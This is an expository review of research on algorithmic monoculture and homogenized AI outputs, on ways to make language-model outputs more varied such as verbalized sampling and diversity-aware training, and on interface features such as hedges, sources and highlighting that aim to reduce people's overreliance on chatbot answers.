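A shared algorithm can do harm even if it is more accurate than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* with a model of two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own recruiter or a somewhat more accurate shared algorithm. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

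Suppose two firms hire from the same pool using the same algorithm, which overrates a weak candidate and ranks her second. The first firm to hire takes the top-ranked candidate, and the second gets the weak one. A recruiter at the second firm would probably have made different mistakes, and might have ranked someone better above her. The second firm also does worse when the first uses a more accurate ranking, because the first is then more likely to take the best candidate. Neither firm considers the harm to the other when choosing how to rank candidates.

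Kleinberg and Raghavan studied two firms that each choose between using an algorithm and using recruiters to hire. They showed that, under fairly general conditions, an algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if both used recruiters. Neither firm is making a mistake, so teaching them when to trust the algorithm would not fix the problem.

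The losses in their examples are small. Sharing an algorithm reduced the value of the firms' hires by about 4% in a case with three candidates, and by about 0.2% in a case with three firms and four candidates. The effect disappears under one standard model of ranking errors, and when the algorithm is much better than the recruiters, sharing it improves the outcome. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) later proved a limit on the loss for any number of firms. If no candidate has negative value, and each source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly, firms that choose selfishly get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement. They call this reassuring, but the guarantee allows losses of up to half, far more than the 4% in the earlier example.

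### The same people rejected everywhere

Kleinberg and Raghavan looked at employers' losses, but applicants can lose too. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term "outcome homogenization" for cases in which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom everyone rejects by the share expected if decisions were independent. If three employers each reject half of all applicants, independent decisions would leave 12.5% rejected by all three. If the actual share is 25%, the score is 2. In their experiments, systems that shared training data reliably scored higher, while sharing an underlying model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it.

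The first field data across employers came four years later. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. The vendor's algorithms, which were not generative AI, scored applicants on how they played a set of online games and recommended rejecting 41.8% of applications on average. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time. If the ten recommendations had been independent and made at the average rate, only about one person in 6,000 would have.

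That comparison exaggerates the algorithms' effect, because some people are weaker candidates and would also do badly with ten human recruiters. Bommasani and colleagues point out that in an earlier study, which sent 83,000 applications to large US firms, rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. But that study's applicants were fictitious and had broadly comparable qualifications, so they should have differed less than real applicants. A simulation provides better evidence that the rejected applicants were not hopeless, because every applicant in it received a recommendation from at least one of the vendor's models.

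Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the usual complaint about exclusion. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be out of work whether employers share an algorithm or not. A candidate whom one firm ranks second may well get the next firm's job, even if both use the same list. They find it more troubling that a shared algorithm gives up the benefit of many independent judgements and favors familiar kinds of candidates over promising unknowns. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 proof.)

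It matters whether the same people are out of work year after year, even when the total number of jobs is unchanged. Pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for any application within 330 days, so one poor result could hurt someone's job search for most of a year.

Kim and colleagues found both harms and benefits when they simulated hiring by firms that rely on similar language models. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés, and each simulated firm interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, almost everyone would have gotten an interview somewhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, though some of them may have been poor fits. But when each firm could hire only one person, successful applicants were more likely to get a job they preferred if all the firms used the same model, because the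 favorites had several offers to choose from. Firms hired the best people when they used five recent models, one from each of five companies, even though those models' ratings were more alike than those of randomly chosen models.

### Training on model-written text

Model outputs also end up on the web, where developers collect text to train the next models. Repeated training on model output can cause model collapse. In the best-known demonstration, published in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, fine-tuned the next version on the first one's output, and repeated the process. After several rounds, the model produced repetitive nonsense. Rare content disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 texts, and a model writes 1,000 new texts, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of including it. There is a 37% chance that none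 of them contains the fact, in which case a model trained only on those texts can't learn it.

Collapse of this kind depends on discarding the original text. Shumailov's team found only minor damage when they kept a tenth of it. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that errors stop accumulating if each generation of models trains on the human text plus all the model-written text so far. That is closer to what developers do, since they keep their old data and often filter or check what models write. Models have continued to improve while developers have trained them on increasing amounts of model-written text, so general collapse now looks unlikely.

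Keeping human text stops rare content from vanishing, but variety can still decline more slowly as that content becomes a smaller share of the whole. If 5% of human texts express a minority view and only 1% of model-written texts do, an equal mix of the two contains 3%. Variety can also fall while quality improves, as it did in the Think line of Olmo 3 after training on other models' solutions.

People may also be part of this loop. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* that users absorb a model's common phrases and ideas and repeat them in their own writing, which then becomes training data. There is evidence for the separate steps, but it doesn't establish how strong the whole loop is.

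### Does sameness make groups less intelligent?

Sourati and colleagues argue more broadly that this loop threatens collective intelligence, a group's ability to solve problems that its members could not solve alone. They argue that groups do well when members reason in different ways. Language models tend to produce typical answers, and people defer to them, so groups that use the same few models will lose some of their collective intelligence.

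When people rely on the same output, their individual estimates can improve while the average of those estimates gets worse. Suppose four people guess the weight of a 100-kilogram crate. Alone, they say 70, 90, 120 and 140. They are wrong by 25 kilograms on average, but their errors partly cancel, so the average guess is 105. If they all instead repeat a chatbot's answer of 110, three of them are closer than before and the fourth is no further off. Yet the average guess is now wrong by 10 kilograms instead of 5.

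If the chatbot had said 102, the group would have done better too. The argument therefore depends on whether the model's extra accuracy outweighs the lost variety, which will differ from task to task. It also depends on whether anyone combines the answers. If each person is guessing the weight of their own crate, averaging the guesses helps no one.

Sourati and colleagues sometimes overstate their case. They write that groups whose members reason differently "consistently outperform" groups of the most able individuals, but the 2004 study they cite, by Lu Hong and Scott Page, relies on a mathematical model that requires particular conditions. They also say that convergence on "even optimal algorithms" can make decisions worse. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a perfect ranking would not have this effect, because both firms would get the best people available. Their article is an opinion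 piece that takes much of its evidence from short experiments, and they acknowledge that long-term studies are missing.

The case against relying on similar outputs is strongest for problems with no known answer, such as choosing which explanations of a disease to investigate. If every laboratory asks a model for the most promising idea and tests the same one, all their work is wasted if the idea is wrong, and only a few of them were needed if it is right. This can happen even though each laboratory may have been sensible to follow the advice.

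### When uniformity is useful

Some sameness is worth having. Peter and colleagues note that making a model more accurate and less toxic also narrows its output. Sourati and colleagues accept that too much diversity makes it harder for people to communicate and coordinate, and that a standard language can protect speakers of stigmatized dialects from prejudice.

Safety procedures are the clearest case in which people benefit from similar outputs. A surgical team should count its instruments the same way every time, so that a nurse who joins halfway through knows what has been done and notices if someone skips a step. Pilots who have never met can fly together because they use the same checklists. If a hospital's chatbot described the procedure differently to each member of staff, the differences would be dangerous even if every version were sound.

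A shared procedure is also easier to inspect and correct. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination in hiring may be easier to find in one algorithm than in the combined effects of many. But an error in a shared procedure reaches everyone who follows it, so the people who check it should not all rely on the model that helped write it. For example, a hospital can have every nurse use the same dosage table and still ask a pharmacist to calculate the doses separately before anyone uses the table.

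## Ways to make model outputs and joint work more varied

When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for a joke about coffee, all three gave the same one. A user who wants a different joke can reword the request. Companies that build products on these models can change how the software samples answers or add instructions to every prompt. Developers can retrain the model, and teams can change which parts of a job they give to AI.

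### Turning up the randomness

Many models have a temperature setting that programmers can often change, though most chatbot apps hide it. The software raises each possible next token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the next token after "Time is a" is "river" with probability 0.90, "thief" with 0.08 and "sandwich" with 0.02. At a temperature of 2, these probabilities become about 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10.

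The temperature setting applies to every token, though, and most unlikely tokens are unlikely because they don't fit, so very high temperatures produce gibberish. If each token had a 1% chance of being a misfit, a 300-token story would have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

Min-p sampling, which Jiang and colleagues tried without much success, is meant to allow more randomness while keeping the text coherent. It discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. But it may not add any variety. Its inventors asked people to rate its output, and Schaeffer and colleagues report that a reanalysis of those ratings, also led by Schaeffer, found no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, variety or the balance between them.

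### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues also reworded the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" in five ways, and did the same for 11 other topics. One rewording added the word "creative", one asked for an original metaphor without clichés, and one asked for inspiration from an unexpected field. Another told the model that it was a poet known for startling images. The last asked it to consider what most language models would write and then do something different. For each topic and wording, they collected 50 answers from each of 15 models.

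All five rewordings increased variety on most of the embedding measures, and the poet prompt had the largest effect. For the average model, it raised the effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a set of embeddings spreads over, from 17 to 29.

With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share also fell, from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could sort by idea. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model also failed to assign an idea to 39% to 45% of the answers to those rewordings, compared with 20% of the answers to the plain request. The unsorted answers may contain new ideas or may just be muddled.

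The rewordings reduced repetition within each model's answers more than they increased differences between models. On one measure, the average distance between different models' typical answers didn't clearly increase. But the pooled answers of all 15 models became more varied, so people using such prompts should, as a group, get more varied metaphors. Nobody checked whether the metaphors were good.

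Instructions like these can still leave models well short of the variety among people, as Wenger and Kenett's experiment showed.

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues proposed a more systematic prompt, which they call verbalized sampling. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model for several answers, usually five, with a probability for each.
2. Draw one answer at random, either with equal chances or in proportion to the probabilities.
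3. If more answers are needed, repeat the request.

A prompt adapted from theirs might read:

> Give me five possible openings for a short story about a bear, with a probability for each. Choose unusual openings, so that every probability is below 0.10.

Suppose the model gives its five openings probabilities of 0.08, 0.06, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. These add up to 0.20, so drawing in proportion to them gives the openings chances of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%. An equal draw gives each a 20% chance. Lowering the 0.10 limit in the prompt makes the answers more varied.

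Zhang and colleagues argue that this works because a model's most likely response depends on what the user asks for. When a user asks for one joke, the most likely response is the most typical joke, but when the user asks for several jokes with their probabilities, it is a set that resembles the range of jokes the model learned in pretraining.

The model writes these probabilities as text and doesn't read them from its internal calculations, but they can be informative. When asked for US states, models that answered directly kept naming California and Texas. But the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote, averaged over ten trials, roughly matched how often each state appears in a large collection of pretraining text.

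Verbalized sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests, measured by embedding distance. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | Direct request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all of the gain for jokes but did almost nothing for stories without the probabilities. So for some tasks, most of the benefit seems to come from having the model write several answers together. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also found that asking for all the answers in one prompt gave a more varied set than asking for one or two at a time.

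The effect on quality is mixed. An AI judge rated the poems about as highly as those from other methods, but the basic version of verbalized sampling lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models. Asking larger models to reason first, or to give the answers over several turns, improved their scores instead. Very long lists made the answers worse. On questions with many right answers, such as naming a US state, nearly all the answers were still correct.

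The extra variety also helped with training. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 math problems with each method, then fine-tuned small models on them. Training on problems from direct requests lowered the small models' average accuracy on three math tests from 32.8% to 30.6%, while training on problems from the three versions of verbalized sampling raised it to between 36.1% and 37.5%.

### Does the variety reach different users?

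A model writing a list can avoid repeating itself because its earlier answers are part of the text it is continuing. But two users get separate lists, which could be nearly the same. Zhang and colleagues don't report variety between lists separately, though their figures give a rough idea of it. They collected 30 answers to each writing request, in six lists of five, so 375 of the 435 possible pairs of answers came from different lists.

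In one test, researchers asked a Tülu 3 model for poems, and verbalized sampling raised the average distance between poems from 10.8% to about 30%. Even if poems in the same list had nothing in common, poems from different lists would have to differ by about 19% on average to reach 30% overall, which is still more than the original 10.8%. Different users should therefore get more varied poems too.

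That assumes users pick an answer at random or keep the whole list. If a thousand bakers each get five slogans and choose their favorite, many may still choose the same one. No one has tested how much variety remains after users choose.

A company with access to several models could also send each request to the one that gives the most varied good answers. Liu and colleagues scored sets of 50 answers by the total quality of the distinct ones, as a percentage of the highest possible total. On requests from real users, the best single model of the 18 tested scored 23.8%, while choosing the best model for each request with hindsight scored 33.0%. A program they trained to predict the best model for each request scored 26.3%. Choosing a model at random scored 18.1%, so switching models without knowing their strengths can give worse sets of answers than always using the best single model.

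### Can prompts replace retraining?

Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to fix the problem in training, so that users don't have to do anything. Their evidence was that answers stayed similar under min-p sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that one sampling method's failure is weak evidence about other methods, and even weaker if that method never increased variety in the first place.

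Karouzos and colleagues also say that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone. But the change they tested was making the Olmo 3 Think models skip their reasoning, which is weak evidence about whether rewording prompts or asking for lists would help.

The rewordings and verbalized sampling made answers more varied without retraining, but prompts haven't restored all of the lost variety. The Tülu 3 model kept about 67% of its base model's variety with verbalized sampling, compared with 24% with direct requests. Some of the missing third may have been poor writing that isn't worth restoring.

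Jiang and colleagues make a stronger point about convenience, since most people will never ask a model for a probability distribution of responses. Even so, a company can add that instruction to its product without retraining the model or involving its users.

### Training that keeps more answers

Developers could also change training so that it preserves variety. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) lists several alternatives to ordinary preference training. One of them, DivPO, favors answers that are both good and rare. If a model writes 20 stories and 12 of the good ones are about lighthouses, DivPO would choose a good story about something else as the example to imitate. Another, CRPO, adds rewards for novelty and surprise to the reward for usefulness.

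Fine-tuning a model on example answers from more sources can also restore variety. Karouzos and colleagues report that it recovered a median of 40% of the variety the Olmo 3 Think model had lost. This suggests that developers who train on model-written answers should use more than one or two models to write them.

Skobelev and colleagues, whose September 2026 experiments brought small models close to human variety on surveys, also proved a limit on how far a well-trained model can differ from its target. The probability that two answers to the same prompt match can differ between the model and the target by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. For example, if the target has ten equally common answers, two of them match 10% of the time. With a divergence of 0.0025, the model's answers match at most 15% of the time, which is equivalent to having at least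 6.7 equally common answers.

The limit is useful only when the model is very close to the target. At a divergence of 1 or more, which is easy to reach with long texts, the limit rules out nothing. The experiments covered survey answers and computer programs, so they don't show that the approach works for stories. The approach also requires enough varied human answers to learn from, and these may be hard to find for creative requests now that so much online writing comes from chatbots.

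Two newer methods train a model to vary its answers on demand. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses mode tokens, which are labels that steer the model toward different kinds of answer. *PRISM* (2026, unrelated to the set of prompts with the same name) trains a model to produce different correct solutions when sampled repeatedly. In math and coding, this training kept answers varied during later reinforcement learning. Developers have their own reason to want this variety, because a model that keeps trying the same solution learns little new from reinforcement learning.

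### Varied stories, one correct sum

Any reward for rare answers has to depend on the task. A rare story can be as good as a common one, but a rare answer to "What is 14 times 14?" is almost certainly wrong. If a model were asked for five different answers to that question, at least four of them would be wrong.

It also matters whether outputs vary for one user or between users. According to Dhingra, current models tend to put several perspectives into one answer and then give much the same answer to everyone. On a contested political question, for example, every reader may see the same five views. By contrast, a chatbot that helps people write novels should suggest different plots to different people but remember each person's plot from one day to the next.

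Prompts can limit variety to requests that have many good answers, and so can training that rewards variety only among good answers to those requests. A temperature setting can't, because raising it makes arithmetic more random along with stories.

### Working with two assistants

People can also change how they use existing models. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had 247 people each write an argumentative essay and a creative one. Some wrote alone, some used either Claude or ChatGPT, and some used both, with each assistant given a different role. For a creative essay, one assistant might comment on imagination and voice while the other commented on structure. The assistants gave short feedback instead of writing drafts.

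The researchers extracted the main ideas from each essay and compared them across writers who had the same prompt. Average similarity was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 for those with one assistant and 0.737 for those with two. Using either one or two assistants improved the essays by about a quarter to a third of a point on a five-point scale.

Two assistants seemed to preserve variety across people, but the evidence is weak. The difference between one assistant and two was not statistically significant (p = 0.065), and one assistant had raised similarity by only 0.013. People with two assistants had both a second model and specialized roles, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. They were also more likely to feel overwhelmed or confused. One said suggestions from both assistants made it harder to focus.

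### Where people fit in a chain of AI work

In Jo and Raghavan's experiment, people's stories became more alike even when they wrote down their own ideas before opening a chatbot.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested planning under more controlled conditions. Each story came from a chain of steps, with a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. In some chains a different person did each step, and in others GPT-4 Turbo did everything. In the rest, people did one kind of work and AI did the others. The researchers measured the average embedding distance between stories that different chains produced from the same prompt, so the scores reflect variety across people.

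Stories averaged 0.53 when people did everything and 0.19 when AI did. The mixed chains fell in between:

| Work done by people | Variety of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Revising | 0.40 |

Reviewing made no detectable difference, because reviewers could only comment and the AI often made little use of their comments. Human drafts were initially about as varied as drafts the AI wrote from human plans, but the AI's revisions removed about twice as much variety from the human drafts. When people revised a story, they often cut or changed parts of the plot, while the AI mostly reworded the existing text.

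Li and colleagues recommend planning as the best role for people, because it added variety while keeping the stories as creative as the AI's. Human revision added slightly more variety, but those stories had the lowest average creativity rating, 4.54 out of 7, compared with 5.10 for all-AI stories. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so it's uncertain whether human revision makes stories less creative. The comparison also favors revision in one respect, because each of those chains had two human revisers, while each chain with human planning had only one planner. The study used GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, at a low temperature of 0.5, so a current model might start from a different level of variety.

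Human planning closed roughly half of the gap in variety between all-AI and all-human stories. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that work is less varied when people supply the ideas and AI writes the text than when people work alone. In the chains, the AI had to work from a written human plan. Planning didn't prevent similarity in Jo and Raghavan's experiment, perhaps because most participants asked the chatbot for a complete draft and may have left out much of their plans.

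Li and colleagues didn't test a chain in which people both wrote the plan and made the final revisions, although many careful writers probably use a chatbot this way.

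## Design features meant to reduce overreliance

More varied answers don't help people notice which ones are wrong, but designers can help by changing what people see and do before they accept an answer. A chatbot can explain its answer, indicate uncertainty, link to sources, mark the parts most likely to be wrong, or make people wait. A good feature makes people accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject right ones. Both conditions matter, because hiding every answer would end overreliance but make the app useless.

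### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they see or accept an answer. Before chatbots were common, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions. The 199 participants saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the questions it chose the wrong ingredient to replace. Some participants had to answer before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

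When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design chose its ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. The three forcing designs worked about equally well, but they prevented less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the wrong suggestions. On the same questions, people picked the right ingredient 49% of the time with no AI, 27% with forcing and 8% with immediate suggestions.

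Across all the questions, forcing hardly changed accuracy (57% compared with 56%). Those averages imply that people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, so they probably also rejected some good advice. They rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64).

Tests with language models have been less encouraging. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people attempted logic questions from a law-school entrance exam and estimated quantities from images, first alone and then with a model's advice. The advice included a disclaimer, highlighted its uncertain parts, or left the answer implicit. These changes reduced overreliance but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, presumably because people also rejected more good advice.

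Another way to make people think is to ask them questions about the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five tasks, such as summarizing a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. Before giving feedback, some participants had to identify an assumption behind one step of the plan. Others had to say what would happen if a key step failed. Some did both, and some did neither.

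People asked about assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people asked what would happen if a step failed missed the most. Neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question works best, but their analysis adjusting for differences between people and tasks links it to less accurate feedback. That analysis ranks all four groups in the reverse order of the raw figures and also reverses the finding that people did worse on drafts with errors. This may be because it counted inaccurate feedback as accurate, in which case it would support the assumptions question. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is weak evidence for or against that question.

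The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company, tested a chatbot that prompts people to reflect. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US, who answered questions designed to trigger common biases. One group had no AI, a second could choose whether to consult a chatbot, and a third had to consult it before answering. The fourth had to consult a version that encouraged reflection instead of giving answers.

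In one question, people had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then learned that a better room was free. Without AI, those who had already paid $300 were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel than those who had paid a $30 deposit. The gap fell to 16 points among people who had to consult the plain chatbot, but the reflective version made no significant difference. In another question, a taxi driver had been delayed once on the route that was usually more reliable. The delay made people 32 points more likely to choose the worse route next time without AI, but only 10 points more likely when they had to consult the plain chatbot. The reflective version was significantly less effective than the compulsory plain chatbot.

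The plain chatbot also gave some bad advice. When people were choosing a magazine subscription, it could identify one option as a decoy meant to make another look like a bargain, yet still recommend the supposed bargain. The decoy swayed people more when they had to consult this chatbot, an effect BIT did not report for the reflective version. A chatbot that withholds its answer may therefore protect people from bad advice while also depriving them of good advice.

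BIT measured bias rather than how often people accepted wrong answers, so this is only indirect evidence about overreliance. Many people also dropped out. Only 65% finished with the reflective chatbot and 70% with the compulsory plain one, compared with 94% without AI. When participants later answered similar questions without AI, BIT found no significant differences between the groups.

### Explanations

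In many early trials, showing people an AI's explanation for its advice made them more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations should help people spot wrong answers by letting them check the reasoning for flaws, but researchers think many participants didn't examine the explanations closely and took their presence as a sign that the AI was competent.

The same thing happens with chatbots. In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. The researchers added an explanation, links to sources, both or neither to the answer. The table shows how often people gave the chatbot's answer as their own.

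| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

(People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

An explanation made people more likely to accept the chatbot's answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. It also made them more confident and less interested in asking a follow-up question.

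Vasconcelos and colleagues showed in their maze experiments that explanations can reduce overreliance in some situations. They theorize that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefit, so an explanation helps if it makes checking easier. For example, seeing whether a route drawn through a large maze crosses a wall takes less work than solving the maze. But a paragraph of fluent reasons for a medical diagnosis may be no easier to check than the diagnosis itself.

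A chatbot's explanation may also have little to do with how it reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 doctoral thesis by Jingyi Sun, warns that such explanations can give people unjustified confidence. In Kim and colleagues' think-aloud sessions, nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's explanations at least partly reflected how it had arrived at its answers.

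The thesis includes a test of a different kind of explanation, which describes why the AI is unsure. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to evaluate an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. People could use each verdict or ask for more research. When the AI explained its uncertainty, they used 32% of the wrong verdicts and 71% of the right ones. The figures were 39% and 76% when it explained its verdict, and 36% and 73% when it gave no explanation. The type of explanation made no statistically significant difference, and some participants found the explanations of uncertainty confusing.

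### Admitting doubt

A chatbot can also say that it isn't sure. In a 2024 experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from an AI search tool that was wrong half the time. For one group, some of the tool's answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For another, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

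People got 64% of the questions right when the tool never hedged, 68% when it used impersonal hedges, and 73% when it used first-person hedges. The improvement from impersonal hedges was not significant. People without the tool got 74% right, so first-person hedges only brought accuracy back to about what it would have been without AI.

In the first-person group, people accepted 48% of wrong answers with a hedge and 56% without one. They accepted 89% of right answers with a hedge and 92% without one. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the tool in the future.

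The exact wording of a hedge strongly affects how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% with "I'm pretty certain it's". Few speakers would intend such a large difference between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain". A strong hedge makes people ignore an answer almost entirely, which is a problem if the answer is right.

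Hedges are therefore useful only if they appear mainly on wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong, and hedges all 1,000. If people respond as they did in the medical experiment, they will accept about two fewer wrong answers and reject about 29 more right ones. If the model hedges only the 20 wrong answers, people will still accept about two fewer of them, without rejecting any more right ones.

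A model needs well-calibrated confidence to hedge this selectively, meaning that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Chang Liu and colleagues describe poor calibration as a persistent weakness of this approach. Kelly and colleagues found that current models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI differ in how often they hedge when wrong.

Inaccurate confidence figures can mislead people, because people rely on them. Warren and colleagues balanced the claims in their study so that the AI's stated certainty was unrelated to whether it was right. People still used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its stated certainty was above 50%, and 47% of the time when it was lower.

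### Sources and visible contradictions

Links to sources did better than explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Compared with a bare answer, they raised acceptance of right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78% to 68%. They also added about 11 seconds per question when the chatbot was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong. Most chatbots already explain their answers, so the effect of adding sources to an explanation may be more relevant. In that comparison, sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 83% to 77% and left acceptance of right ones about the same.

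These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the sources a chatbot gives. An irrelevant or invented source could make a wrong answer look more credible to anyone who doesn't open it. Participants clicked on a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never clicked. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway.

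At the rates in the table, removing explanations to make people read the sources would lead to more right answers only if the chatbot was right less than about 57% of the time. With a more accurate chatbot, the extra right answers that people accept because of the explanation outweigh the extra wrong ones.

People are more likely to read evidence if it is easy to reach. Warren and colleagues put two documents in the same window as each AI verdict, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Explanations seemed to discourage reading, as 83% of participants without one opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one.

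Warren and colleagues found that people used 73% of the AI's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. That is a much larger difference than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but it may not be due to the evidence. All participants had access to the documents, so there was no comparison group without evidence, and they could ask for more research without penalty. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants judged the evidence by its appearance, trusting a document more because it contained statistics.

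Contradictions within an answer can also alert people to errors. Three of the 12 wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment contradicted themselves. In one, more than two-thirds of South Americans supposedly lived in Brazil, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictory and consistent explanations were for different questions, so the contradictions may not account for the whole gap.

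Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. They didn't test this, and none of the correct answers in their study contained a contradiction, so it is unclear how often people would reject a correct answer because of a minor contradiction.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on shopping for a car, the second of which tested highlighting. In the first, 90 people chose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and others a search tool that ran on GPT-3.5.

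People took an average of 1.6 minutes per choice with the AI tool, compared with 3.4 minutes with the search engine. On the first four pairs of vehicles, they were about equally accurate, at 95% with AI and 92% with the search engine. The fifth pair included a Toyota 4Runner, and the model often gave its cargo space with the seats up instead of down. Accuracy on that pair was 47% with AI and 93% with the search engine.

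Everyone who used AI on the fifth pair chose correctly if the tool gave them accurate information and wrongly if it didn't. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked again about a particular vehicle or measurement. AI users still rated their results as reliable as search engine users rated theirs, and they liked the experience much more (4.4 out of 5 versus 3.1).

In the second experiment, 120 people compared three pairs of SUVs with an AI tool. For some, the tool highlighted measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. For others, it also highlighted the more probable ones in green. The rest saw plain text. Accuracy on the first two pairs was high in all three groups. On the third pair, which the researchers had set up to produce errors, accuracy was 26% with plain text, 53% with red highlights and 58% with red and green.

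The highlights worked mainly by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among participants who began the third task with a full comparison of both vehicles, about half of those who saw highlights asked a useful follow-up question, while hardly anyone who saw plain text did. The extra questions took time, and people who saw highlights rated the experience slightly lower, though the difference was not significant.

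The experiment made highlighting look better than it might be in practice. Spatharioti and colleagues had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first question in the third task, so anyone who asked again would get a correct answer, whereas a real model may repeat its mistake. The model also tended to give the wrong numbers a low probability, so the red highlights appeared on the errors. If a model gave a wrong number a high probability, there would be no warning, and the number could even be highlighted in green. Despite these advantages, more than 40% of people with highlights still chose the wrong vehicle.

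Token probability may not be the best basis for highlights. Spatharioti and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on AI-written code in which highlighting the parts programmers were likely to edit worked better than highlighting the parts the model had assigned low probabilities.

### Fewer wrong answers without fewer right ones

The table compares how often people accepted wrong and right answers with and without each feature. Differences between rows mean little because the experiments used different tasks.

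| Feature | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Typical session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | 64% → 48% | probably slightly fewer | 15 minutes |
| Explanation | 78% → 83% | 67% → 78% | 15 minutes |
| Sources, no explanation | 78% → 68% | 67% → 73% | 15 minutes |
| Sources added to an explanation | 83% → 77% | 78% → 80% | 15 minutes |
| First-person hedge | 56% → 48% | 92% → 89% | 20 minutes |
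| Highlighting | 74% → 42–47% | no clear change | three short tasks |

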